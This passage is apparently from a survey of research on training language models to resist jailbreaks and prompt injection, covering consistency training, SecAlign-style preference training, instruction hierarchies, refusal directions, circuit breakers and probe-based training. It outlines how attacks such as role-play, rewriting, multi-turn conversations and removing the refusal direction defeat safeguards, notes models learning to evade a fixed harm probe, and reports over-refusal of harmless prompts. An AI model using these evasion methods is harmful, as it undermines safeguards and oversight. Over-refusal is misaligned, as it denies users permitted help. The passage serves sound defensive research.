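| SFT on an older model's answers | 11.2 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| DPO | 3.5 | 8.1 | 83.7 | 63.8 |
| ACT | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| BCT | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |

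BCT and DPO gave similar protection, and both made the model refuse many more harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. The training data contained no harmless requests, and Irpan and colleagues expect that adding some would reduce these refusals. ACT did little against the ClearHarm attacks on Gemini, but on Gemma 2 27B it reduced their success rate from 71.3% to 13.5% without making the model refuse more harmless prompts.

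BCT and ACT also change a model in different ways. In an experiment on training Gemma 3 4B not to adopt users' mistaken opinions, BCT moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, while ACT barely changed the BCT loss. Training Gemini with both methods worked about as well against jailbreaks as BCT alone.

Irpan and colleagues argue that a model's own answers make better training targets than older answers, which may reflect an outdated policy or come from a weaker model. Their jailbreak results only partly support this. On Gemma 3 4B, SFT on an older model's answers reduced attack success on ClearHarm to 3.9%, while BCT, which uses the model's own answers, reduced it only to 33.7%. BCT did preserve general knowledge slightly better on all three models they compared. It also lets developers generate new targets automatically when they change their refusal policy.

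Consistency training teaches a model to treat a disguised request as it treats the plain one, so if it answers the plain request harmfully, it will learn to answer the disguised one harmfully too. Irpan and colleagues filtered their data for this reason. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites evidence that consistency training can make existing misalignment worse. The jailbreak tests used prompts fixed in advance, some of types that appeared in training, so they don't measure robustness to an attacker who adapts.

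### Adversarial Self-Distillation

*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) combines consistency training with a repeated search for attacks. In distillation, a student model learns to match the predictions of a teacher model. In the paper's method, ASD, the student and teacher are copies of the same model that read different prompts.

Each round starts with new attacks on the current model, including optimised text, rewriting, small random changes and natural prompts from a diffusion model. The researchers keep attacks that get a harmful answer, up to 16 for each combination of request and attack type. They drop any request that the model answers harmfully even in its plain form. They then freeze a copy of the model as that round's teacher.

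The student receives a disguised request x̃ and generates an answer. If a judge scores the answer as harmful, the teacher receives the plain request x followed by the student's answer, and computes its own next-token probabilities at every position. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. Both the student and the teacher start the next round as copies of the trained student.

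Suppose the student has begun to explain how to carry out a harmful request. The teacher is given the same partial answer but with the undisguised request, so it may assign a high probability to a word that starts a refusal. The student then learns to refuse at that point. Qi and colleagues' recovery examples teach something similar using harmful text prepared in advance, whereas ASD uses text that the current model writes under attack.

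At each position, let p(v) be the student's probability for token v and q(v) the teacher's. The loss at that position is the reverse KL divergence:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

It is called "reverse" because the average uses the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's. It is therefore large when the student gives a high probability to a token to which the teacher gives a low one. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one compliant and one refusing, and the student gives the compliant token a probability of 90% while the teacher gives it 10%. The loss is then about 1.76. If training lowers the student's probability to 20%, the loss falls to about 0.04. To save memory, Akhondzadeh and colleagues store the teacher's probabilities only for its 100 most likely tokens and combine all the others into one.

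The full objective is

L = L_harm + λ × L_benign

L_harm averages the divergence over the positions in each harmful answer and then over the answers. L_benign, the benign anchor, penalises any divergence between the student and the teacher along the student's answer to an ordinary prompt, with both models given the same prompt. The experiments used λ = 1. For Llama 3 8B, half of the anchor prompts were harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

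ASD had a lower best-of-all attack success rate than DAT on both models tested, but the trained models also refused many harmless prompts. The attacks used in training eventually gave the model little to learn from. In the fifth round on Qwen2.5 14B, only one of 180 sampled answers contributed to the adversarial loss.

### What a loss on fixed answers leaves undetermined

Akhondzadeh and colleagues also explain why training on fixed answers may not teach recovery. Let r(x, w) be the probability that a model's finished answer to request x contains an explicit refusal, given that the answer starts with the text w. This satisfies

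r(x, w) = Σ_v π(v | x, w) × r(x, w + v)

where w + v is the text w followed by token v. The chance of recovery from w therefore depends only on the model's predictions at w and after it.

Suppose training evaluates a model only along one fixed refusal, and w is a compliant opening. No position in the refusal comes after w, so the loss doesn't depend on what the model does after w. Two models can have the same loss even though one always recovers from w and the other never does. If both models produce w once in a thousand answers, their overall refusal rates differ by at most 0.1 percentage points.

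DAT evaluates the model partway through a harmful answer, because it lowers the probability of each successive token in a reference answer. However, it does not determine whether the model recovers. Once the reference token is unlikely, the model may switch to a refusal or continue the harmful answer in different words, and the loss can be the same in both cases.

These proofs, like Young's argument about shallow alignment, assume that a model's predictions after different texts can vary independently, which isn't true of real models. The propositions show what the loss guarantees, but a model may learn more than that.

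ASD's own guarantee concerns the gap between the student and the teacher. Let K(w) be the expected sum of the reverse KL divergences at all positions after w, averaged over the student's possible continuations. Then

|r_student(x̃, w) − r_teacher(x, w)| ≤ √(K(w) / 2)

The sum K(w) equals the KL divergence between the student's and the teacher's distributions over complete continuations. Pinsker's inequality limits how much the probability of any event, here a refusal, can differ between two distributions with a given KL divergence.

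If K(w) is 0.02, the two recovery probabilities differ by at most 10 percentage points. The student therefore recovers at least 80% of the time if the teacher recovers 90% of the time, but at most 15% if the teacher recovers only 5%. Matching the teacher helps only if the teacher is safe, so for Llama, the researchers told the teacher in an extra instruction that the request was harmful and that it must refuse. Their filter also removes requests that the teacher answers harmfully from the start, but it doesn't check whether the teacher can recover from a compliant opening.

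The bound also requires very close agreement over a long answer. An average divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 2 over 200 tokens, at which point the bound allows any difference. The actual training loss averages over positions instead of summing, covers only answers judged harmful, and combines the less likely tokens. A low training loss therefore doesn't guarantee a small K(w).

### Answering as if the planted instruction were absent

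The same approach suits prompt injection, because researchers can create an attack by adding an instruction to an ordinary document. The model's answer to the original document then shows how it should respond to the altered one. In the defences below, the software around the model marks untrusted text with a separate message type, and training teaches the model to use that text as information without following instructions in it. These defences assume that the software can identify untrusted text and that the user is honest, so they don't address jailbreaks.

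*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) trained models with DPO on simulated injections. In one example, the user asks for a Python function, and the data specifies that it should check whether a number is prime. The researchers add a question about dinosaurs to the data. The preferred answer is the function, and the rejected answer is about dinosaurs. Both answers come from an existing dataset, so nobody has to label them.

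An earlier defence, StruQ, used SFT on the preferred answers alone. SecAlign also uses the rejected answers, because SFT does little to make a particular bad answer less likely. In Llama 7B, the average log-probability of the rejected answers fell to about −140 with StruQ and about −300 with SecAlign. On Mistral 7B, the strongest optimisation attacks succeeded 27% of the time against StruQ and 1% against SecAlign. On Llama 3 8B, the rates were 45% and 8%. The test was narrow, covering only 208 inputs, and the planted instruction was always to print the same short phrase.

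*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) later found that SecAlign made models much worse as agents. On AgentDojo, a test of agents that use software tools, the share of tasks that Llama 3.3 70B completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign's training examples had always put the planted instruction last, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction, even when it came from the user. Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the planted instructions at the start of the data. It also replaces the dataset's answers with the model's own answers to the clean inputs, as BCT does. The resulting model completed 84.5% of the tasks, and injections succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the undefended model.

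The experiments with Meta-SecAlign support self-generated targets more clearly than the jailbreak experiments with BCT do. On SEP, a test of whether models separate instructions from data, injections succeeded 4.0% of the time when the model trained on its own answers and 36.2% when it trained on answers from GPT-5, a stronger model. Adaptive attacks later defeated Meta-SecAlign in most cases.

### Feedback on each token and a safer reference

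A possible weakness of DPO is that it judges an answer as a whole. A model under attack may answer the user's question correctly and then obey the planted instruction. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the user asks for an explanation of biodiversity and the document contains an instruction to add a sentence about winter. Most of the answer is good, and only the last sentence should count against it.

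SecOPD works much like ASD. The student answers the input with the injection, and a frozen copy of the original model scores each token of that answer while reading the clean input. The feedback for token z_t is

A_t = log π_0(z_t | x_clean, z_<t) − log π_θ(z_t | x_injected, z_<t)

It is negative when the student assigns the token a higher probability than the teacher does, as at the start of the sentence about winter. Training then makes that token less likely without penalising the rest of the answer.

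Peng and colleagues compared SecOPD with Meta-SecAlign and with GRPO, which here gave each answer a single reward for ignoring the injection. They trained all three versions of Qwen3.6 27B on data from the same source. The "trained attacker" in the table is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to break the particular model it faced. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Attack success, fixed injections (SEP) | Attack success, trained attacker (SEP) | Attack success, fixed injections (AgentDojo) | Average on seven ability tests |
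|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 99.4 | 97.9 | 26.7 | 88.1 |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9 | 94.0 | 5.5 | 88.5 |
| GRPO | 15.0 | 61.2 | 0.7 | 83.1 |
| SecOPD | 1.3 | 9.0 | 4.7 | 88.1 |

SecOPD trained only on simple injections fixed in advance, so its advantage against the trained attacker didn't come from practice against stronger attacks. GRPO also trained on the model's own answers, which suggests SecOPD's feedback on each token made much of the difference. GRPO did better on AgentDojo but completed fewer ordinary tasks there (82.5%, versus 90.7% for SecOPD).

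Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, keep the preference pairs and correct a different problem. In Meta-SecAlign, DPO keeps the trained model close to a reference that obeys the attacker, namely the undefended model reading the injected input. An ideal reference would ignore the injection and otherwise behave like the original model. No such model exists, but its predictions on the training examples are easy to obtain, because they are the original model's predictions on the clean inputs. The loss becomes

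L_SecPO = −log σ(β × [log(π_θ(y_w | x_injected) / π_0(y_w | x_clean)) − log(π_θ(y_l | x_injected) / π_0(y_l | x_clean))])

SecPO differs from DPO only in giving the original model the clean input. Each example's gradient still points in the same direction, but its size now depends on how strongly the injection affected the original model. Suppose β is 0.1 and the injection raised the log-odds of the rejected answer over the preferred one by 50. Once DPO's bracket times β reaches 5, the example's weight is only 0.007 under DPO but still 0.5 under SecPO. SecPO therefore keeps training for longer on the examples where the original model was most vulnerable.

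Chen and colleagues combined this loss with adversarial training. For each example, an attacker model proposed eight injections in each of 30 rounds, using a judge's feedback to improve them, and training used the best of the 240. Continuous attacks on embeddings, which had worked against jailbreaks, were not effective here. The full process took 18 hours on 16 GPUs for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers then reused the stored injections to train Qwen3.6 27B without a second search.

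On Qwen, the trained attacker's success rate fell to 1.8%. In AgentDojo, another adaptive attack with up to 800 tries per case succeeded in 81.3% of 80 cases against the original model, 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% against SecPO. The model still completed 90.7% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 89.7% before training. The AgentDojo tests also used a simple defence that repeats the user's request, so the 8.8% figure isn't due to training alone. Across three adaptive attacks, adversarial training cut success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5 compared with Meta-SecAlign, and the new loss cut them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

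### Training on a ranking of instruction sources

A model often receives instructions from several legitimate sources, such as the company that runs it, the developer of an application and the user. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared language models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, and proposed that models defer to the more privileged source when instructions conflict. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), this early hierarchy had three levels and was trained into GPT-3.5 with SFT and RLHF.

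*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version from OpenAI, which ranks system messages first, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool results. The rule starts with all possible answers and goes down the ranking, narrowing the set with each source's instructions. If an instruction would leave no acceptable answers, the model ignores it. For example, if the system message requires a certain data format and the user asks for French, the model should do both. If the user asks it to abandon the format, it should keep the format.

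This approach can also cover jailbreaks. When the system message contains a safety policy, a harmful request conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction, however the user words it. The model doesn't need a plain version of the request for comparison.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini with reinforcement learning on tasks that are easy apart from the conflict between instructions, such as keeping a PIN secret or including a particular word. A short program checks each answer, which avoids the errors of a language-model judge. During training, an attacker model writes the lower-ranked message, tests it against the current model and revises it. Some tasks ask for something that only looks forbidden, such as repeating a password that the system message describes as not confidential, so the model can't succeed by refusing whenever it encounters a password.

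Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. In another test, 127 paid workers tried to make the models break higher-ranked instructions, with a bounty for success. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, despite making more attempts per task against the trained model (52 versus 33).

The training tasks included no jailbreaks, but with a safety policy in the system message, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. This suggests that the model learned something more general than the individual tasks. Training without the tasks that only looked forbidden made robustness slightly higher, at 95.7%, but reduced the helpfulness score on safety-related conversations from 77.3% to 61.3%. Even with those tasks, the trained model's win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%.

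The checking programs limit training to conflicts with clear right answers. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) also makes preference pairs by running programs, which carry out two conflicting text-processing instructions. The five-level hierarchy proposed in 2026 instead adjusts the DPO loss for the severity of each violation. Guo and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against their finished model on the same kinds of task. The attacker's success rate started low but rose steadily during training.

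## The case for changing the model's internal representations

An attacker can word a harmful request in more ways than training on attacks can cover, but the harmful answer varies much less. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) therefore argue that training should act on the representations a model forms while it writes harmful text, since these should be much the same whichever attack was used. Developers would then need a good collection of harmful outputs but wouldn't have to foresee the attacks. The defence could also interrupt at any token, so an attacker would have to evade it throughout a long answer.

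Changing a model's internal representations can make it robust to adversarial prompts only if harmful text produces a recognisable internal pattern no matter what came before it.

### A direction that controls refusal

The best-known evidence for such patterns concerns refusal. Researchers can measure how strongly a token's activation vector points in a given direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they compared the average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions:

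r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

They calculated this difference at every layer, for the tokens between the user's instruction and the model's answer, and kept the vector that controlled refusal best on separate examples. This vector is the refusal direction. To test it, they removed it from the activations:

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

Here h is an activation vector and r̂ is r scaled to length 1. The product r̂ · h measures how far h points along the refusal direction, and subtracting that component leaves the rest of h unchanged. Without it, the models complied with many harmful requests they had previously refused. Adding r to the activations made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction barely changed scores on most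 ability tests, so refusal seems to be fairly separate from what a model knows.

Removing the refusal direction requires access to the model's internals, but a prompt can have a similar effect. Arditi and colleagues added one suffix, found by an optimisation attack on Qwen 1.8B, to 128 harmful instructions. Activity along the refusal direction fell close to its level for harmless instructions, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. With the attack suffix added, the parts of the model that contributed most to the refusal direction drew mainly on the suffix instead of the request. This analysis covers a single suffix on a small model.

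### Several directions, and a separate one for harm

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later found that more than one direction can control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, they searched for refusal directions using gradients instead of averages. They found cones with up to five dimensions, in which any mixture of the basic directions controls refusal. They also found directions that are independent in the strict sense that removing one doesn't change how strongly the other appears at any layer. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together bypassed refusals more often than removing the direction found by Arditi and colleagues' method. A defence that protects only one direction may therefore leave others open to attack.

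Two studies suggest that the directions still work much like a single control. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and for lack of ability. The directions differed, but steering a model along any of them produced the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and over-refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that the direction for refusing harmful requests is similar across tasks. Removing it cut refusals of such requests from 68% to 20%, so it accounts for most of these refusals but not all.

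Models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, which is a more useful finding for training. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that activations at the last token of the user's instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model complied. At the last token before the answer, they grouped by whether the model would refuse.

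To check that the harmfulness and refusal directions have different effects, Zhao, Huang and colleagues added a question to harmless instructions about whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", although the same push ordinarily makes the model refuse. They also found that some jailbreaks suppress refusal while the harmfulness signal stays strong.

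*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extended this analysis to the tokens of the answer, using three successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. While the model read the prompt, a role-play attack suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal, a rewriting attack suppressed the harmfulness signal but not the refusal signal, and an attack that disguised the request as code suppressed both. Once the model was writing its harmful answer, both signals returned strongly for the role-play and rewriting attacks and more weakly for the code attack. The model could therefore detect harm in its own answer after failing to detect it in the prompt.

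This supports the case for training on the model's internal states while it answers. The rewriting attack also shows that a model can comply even when its refusal direction is active.

### How circuit breakers work

Circuit breakers act on the representations of harmful text directly. Zou and colleagues start with a safety-trained model, keep a frozen copy of it and train on two datasets. The first contains harmful text. Llama 3 would normally refuse a harmful request, which could hide the representations they want to change, so they kept harmful answers in this dataset but removed the requests. The second is a benign anchor with ordinary conversations, plus some refusals for Llama 3. The losses are

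L_reroute = max(0, cos(rep_0(x_harm), rep_θ(x_harm)))

L_retain = ‖rep_0(x_ret) − rep_θ(x_ret)‖

Here rep_0 is the representation in the frozen copy, and rep_θ is the representation in the model being trained. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The rerouting loss therefore pushes the representation of harmful text away from the original until their cosine is 0. The retain loss penalises any change in the representation of ordinary text.

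Training minimises a weighted sum of the rerouting and retaining losses. The rerouting weight starts at its maximum and falls by half, while the retaining weight rises from zero until the two are equal. Zou and colleagues applied the losses at layers 10 and 20. Training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one GPU.

The rerouting loss does not specify what the model should write instead. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) print the replies that the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 8B gave to five plain harmful requests. Four are ordinary refusals, and the fifth starts a sentence, then breaks down into repeated fragments. Zou and colleagues suggest that a system could detect the change in the model's internal activity, stop the answer and show the user a proper message.

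### The original results

In 2024, circuit breakers produced some of the lowest attack success rates yet reported for open models. Zou and colleagues tested two small models on HarmBench requests and compared them with R2D2, an adversarially trained model from the same year. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | R2D2 |
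|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 1.2 | 57.8 | 4.9 | 16.5 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 8.3 | 0.0 | 77.4 | 6.8 | 14.2 |
| Optimised text | 44.5 | 2.5 | 88.7 | 11.2 | 7.8 |
| Rewriting | 18.7 | 7.5 | 69.5 | 23.3 | 59.9 |
| Translation | 19.3 | 3.5 | 34.1 | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| Supplied openings | 84.9 | 3.3 | 95.0 | 4.9 | 46.9 |
| Altered embeddings | 80.4 | 9.6 | 92.1 | 15.7 | 46.3 |
| Altered internal representations | 91.2 | 8.7 | 73.7 | 6.2 | 30.7 |
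| Average of all ten tests | 38.1 | 3.8 | 76.7 | 9.8 | 31.7 |

R2D2 again did well against optimised text, which it had trained on, but poorly against rewritten prompts. The models with circuit breakers had trained on none of these attacks. Circuit breakers also worked outside ordinary chat. When an attacker forced an agent to start its reply with a function call, they cut its compliance with harmful requests from 82% to 14%.

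General ability barely changed. Llama's score on a conversation test went from 8.05 to 8.00, but refusals of ordinary requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. The harmless examples used in training included XSTest, so circuit breakers' good score on that test is not independent evidence that they rarely cause the model to refuse harmless requests.

The 3.8% average also understates Llama's vulnerability because it includes plain requests with no attack. Altering embeddings alone succeeded on 9.6% of requests, so the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded must be at least that high. Stronger adaptive attacks later succeeded far more often, and Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached 100% by altering embeddings more effectively.

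Zou and colleagues also used circuit breakers to train a separate model on each of six categories of harm. Each model was most robust in categories close to the one it was trained on, and training on broad categories such as illegal activities protected against more kinds of harm than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime. Developers who use circuit breakers therefore still have to list the harms they want to prevent, even though they don't have to list attacks.

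In the other experiment, the researchers left the model unchanged and trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a property such as harmfulness from a model's activations. Generation stopped as soon as the probe flagged a token. They set the probe's threshold so that Llama refused 6.2% of ordinary requests, the same rate as with circuit breakers. Over five tests, the better of two probes reduced average attack success from 32.6% to 6.8%, while circuit breakers reduced it to 3.1%. Most of the benefit therefore came from recognising harmful text internally at every token. However, the attacks were not designed to fool the probe, so this comparison probably overstates the probe's robustness.

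### Removing, bending and coupling

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) introduced refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT), which avoids the search that latent adversarial training needs to find a damaging change to the hidden layers. The paper argues that successful attacks all work by removing the refusal direction, and that removing it approximates the most damaging change. During training, ReFAT therefore removes this direction from the activations, as in the formula for h′ above, and trains the model to refuse harmful requests anyway, so the model has to detect harm from the information that remains.

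Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) trains a model to refuse harmful requests even when the direction that represents refusal is removed from its activations. On three models, it considerably improved robustness to a range of attacks and took much less computation than earlier adversarial training. ReFAT assumes that attacks all work by suppressing this one direction, which now looks too strong an assumption. If a model has several independent refusal directions, an attacker can do more harm than removing one of them. In Chua and colleagues' analysis, the rewriting attack succeeded without removing the refusal signal at all. ReFAT can still help against the many attacks that do weaken this signal.

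*Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) proposes a method closer to circuit breakers. RepBend gives a model safe and unsafe texts and compares its representations of them with the original model's. One term in the loss keeps the representations of safe texts where they were, and another pushes those of unsafe texts as far away as possible. In outline, training minimises

‖rep_θ(x_safe) − rep_0(x_safe)‖ − a × ‖rep_θ(x_unsafe) − rep_0(x_unsafe)‖

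where a sets the strength of the push. Distance has no upper limit, whereas the rerouting loss stops once the two representations are at right angles, so RepBend depends more on a good balance between its terms. A further term makes the model's reactions to unsafe texts more alike, so that it refuses consistently instead of producing random text. This addresses the gap in the circuit-breaker objective, which says nothing about the reply.

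HARC, the method that Chua and colleagues developed from their analysis, aims to make recognised harm lead to refusal. Let p_harm and p_ref be the cosines between the model's activations and its harmfulness and refusal directions. For a harmful prompt, the loss is

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is the level that both signals should reach. If m is 0.5, p_harm is 0.6 and p_ref is 0.1, the loss is 0.4, all of it from the weak refusal signal. For a harmless prompt, the loss penalises any positive value of either cosine. HARC applies the same losses to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the answer, so it can act on harm that the model recognises only after it has started writing. The directions move as the model changes, and HARC re-estimates them at intervals.

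The full objective adds a KL penalty on harmless prompts and SFT on refusals. Across four jailbreaks, HARC cut the average attack success rate by a factor of 4.67 on Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75 on Qwen2.5 7B, more than any of six other methods. Over-refusal fell slightly below the original models' level. Part of the gain may come from the refusal examples. The loss raises each of the two signals separately on harmful text and doesn't directly tie them together. An attack that lowers both could still succeed if training has not made them harder to lower.

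### Training a model against its own probes

If a probe can detect harmful text, developers can also use its output as the training signal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) did this without any examples of refusals or preferred answers. At each step, the model writes its own answers, and a probe scores every token as

z(h) = w · h + b

where w and b are the probe's parameters and a positive score indicates harm. Training then minimises

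average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z(h)) + β × KL

A token with a score of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the sum, while one with a score of −1 or lower adds nothing. The KL term anchors the model's behavior on benign prompts. A stronger detector used 16 probes on a transformed version of the activations, with a penalty for each probe.

The model can learn to evade the probe. When the researchers kept the probe fixed, its loss fell to zero, but the model still gave harmful answers. The activations for harmful and harmless text were just as easy to tell apart as before, but they had all shifted to the safe side of the probe's boundary. Updating the probe after every training step solved this, because the boundary then moved with the activations.

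The main experiment used a version of Llama 3 8B from which the researchers had removed refusals. They tested it on 40 harmful requests. The table shows average StrongREJECT scores, where lower is safer.

| Model | No attack | Optimised text | Supplied opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals removed | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Original Llama 3 8B | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| DPO on 750 pairs | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
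| One fixed probe | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| One updated probe | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Sixteen updated probes | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Training helped most clearly against supplied openings, the original Llama's weak point. Mistral 7B, which had never learned to refuse, scored 0.01 in all three tests after training against the 16 probes. Optimised text was a poor test of robustness because it made the unprotected Llama's answers less useful to an attacker, scoring much lower than simply asking.

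Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses, so they don't explain the models' low scores. Often the model changed the subject. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, it gave a recipe for a "bomb" dish of chicken fajitas. Many other responses were broken text, especially from Mistral. Because the models rarely refused, removing the refusal direction afterwards changed their scores by at most 0.07, compared with a rise from 0.09 to 0.76 for the ordinary Llama. The method doesn't always produce broken text, since Qwen3 14B's answers stayed coherent when the researchers trained it against probes for dishonesty.

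Some researchers object to any training against tools that detect what a model is doing, because it could teach models to hide from them. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls such training "the most forbidden technique". The study tested for this by training new linear probes on the finished models and measuring AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one. For Llama, AUROC was 0.89 before training, 0.90 after training against one probe and 0.87 after training against 16. The corresponding figures for Mistral were 0.88, 0.87 and 0.85.

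Probes still worked if they were retrained. The experiment with a fixed probe shows that a developer who kept using the original could have missed the problem entirely. The retrained probes were also not tested against an attacker. The researchers note that attacks designed against internal defences have succeeded before, and they present the method as a proof of concept.

### Harmful text that looks harmless inside

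The main evidence against this approach comes from multi-turn attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues used another language model to attack Llama 3 8B and its circuit-breaker version, with up to ten turns for each of ten harmful goals. An automated judge scored 54.2% of the attacks on the circuit-breaker model as successful, compared with the 3.8% average that Zou and colleagues had reported for single prompts.

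These two figures come from different requests and judges, so it is fairer to compare each study's reduction from its own baseline. Circuit breakers reduced the average by nine-tenths on single prompts, from 38.1% to 3.8%, but by less than a sixth in conversations, from 64.2% to 54.2%. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that the judge did not always agree with their definition of success, but they jailbroke the circuit-breaker model by hand for five of the ten goals and checked those conversations themselves.

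They then examined the five conversations to find out why the circuit breakers had failed. They trained a probe to distinguish the circuit breakers' harmful training data from the benign anchor, which it did with 99.9% accuracy on new single-turn examples. They then had the model read the final harmful answer, with its wording unchanged, after different amounts of the preceding conversation. The more of the conversation the model read, the fewer of the answer's tokens the probe tended to classify as harmful.

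This challenges the approach's central assumption, because a representation depends on everything the model has read so far, so the same harmful text can produce different internal states in different contexts. In these conversations, no single message looked clearly harmful, and the model's representation of the final answer was closer to those of harmless text. The number of turns mattered less than their content, since putting the whole conversation into one prompt gave nearly the same result. The probe might have detected some difference between the datasets other than harmfulness, but a circuit breaker trained on the same data could have the same flaw.

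The failure may come partly from the training data. Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn conversations. X-Boundary, the representation-level method in the *SHALLOWDEFEND* experiments, was trained on multi-turn attacks and resisted most of them. Circuit breakers also did better against multi-turn attacks in the DOOR experiments than in Bullwinkel and colleagues' study. But if developers need examples of each new kind of conversation, they must again collect attacks, which the approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

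Defenders of these methods can reply that making attacks harder is worthwhile even if some still succeed. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' results, how much harder circuit breakers make an attack depends on the request. For a manual on making petrol bombs, they reduced the success rate from 55.6% to 7.1%. If attempts are independent, an attacker would need about 14 conversations on average instead of two. For an illegal drug recipe, the rate stayed at about 23%, so an attacker would need four to five conversations with or without circuit breakers. A language model carried out all of these conversations, so extra attempts take little human effort. The protection is greatest against people who paste in a ready-made jailbreak. Such prompts worked on 77.4% of requests to Mistral 7B without circuit breakers and 6.8% with them.

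## The case for training models to reason about safety before they answer

A reasoning model works through a request in a written chain of thought before it answers. Advocates of safety reasoning want the model to use this step to decide whether it should help. Disguising a harmful request changes its wording but not what the user wants, so a model that works out what the user wants, and why providing it would be harmful, should also refuse requests in disguises it has never seen. Circuit breakers failed in long conversations because the context made the model's internal representations of harmful text resemble those of harmless text. A model that reasons in writing can review the whole conversation before it replies.

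### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI developed the best-known version of this approach for its o-series of reasoning models, which began with o1. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) traces jailbreaks and over-refusal to two features of ordinary safety training. Models have to respond without time to think through difficult cases, and they have to infer the rules from large numbers of labelled examples. In RLHF and similar methods, developers may use a written policy to label answers as good or bad, but they don't train the model on the policy itself.

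Deliberative alignment teaches the text of the policy in four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. The model receives safety-related prompts together with the relevant part of the policy. It writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer, and a reward model with access to the policy filters out poor examples.
3. OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompts and uses the remaining text for SFT. The model can now reproduce the reasoning only by learning what the policy says.
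4. In reinforcement learning, the same reward model scores the model's answers to more prompts.

People don't write the reasoning or the answers used in training. In one published example, a user sent o1 an encoded request for payment methods the police couldn't trace. The model decoded the request in its chain of thought, compared it with the policy on helping people break the law, concluded that the user was trying to trick it, and refused.

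In 2024, o1 did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at refusing StrongREJECT jailbreaks and at answering XSTest's harmless prompts. OpenAI also reported that the training generalised well to unfamiliar situations. However, the other three models did not reason at length before answering, and they differed from o1 in many other ways. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of o1's advantage came from learning the policy, from reasoning, or from greater general ability.

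OpenAI later used deliberative alignment for o3 and, for GPT-5, built on it with safe-completion training. This method trains the model to help as much as the policy allows, instead of choosing between full compliance and refusal. It made answers safer on requests that could have either harmless or harmful uses, but safety stayed about the same on openly malicious requests.

### More time to think

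In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether more reasoning makes models more robust by letting o1-preview and o1-mini spend more computation on each answer. Robustness improved against a variety of attacks, and in many cases the attack success rate approached zero. The researchers did no adversarial training for these tasks and didn't adjust the reasoning to the type of attack. In some important cases, however, more reasoning didn't help. They also explored new attacks aimed at reasoning models.

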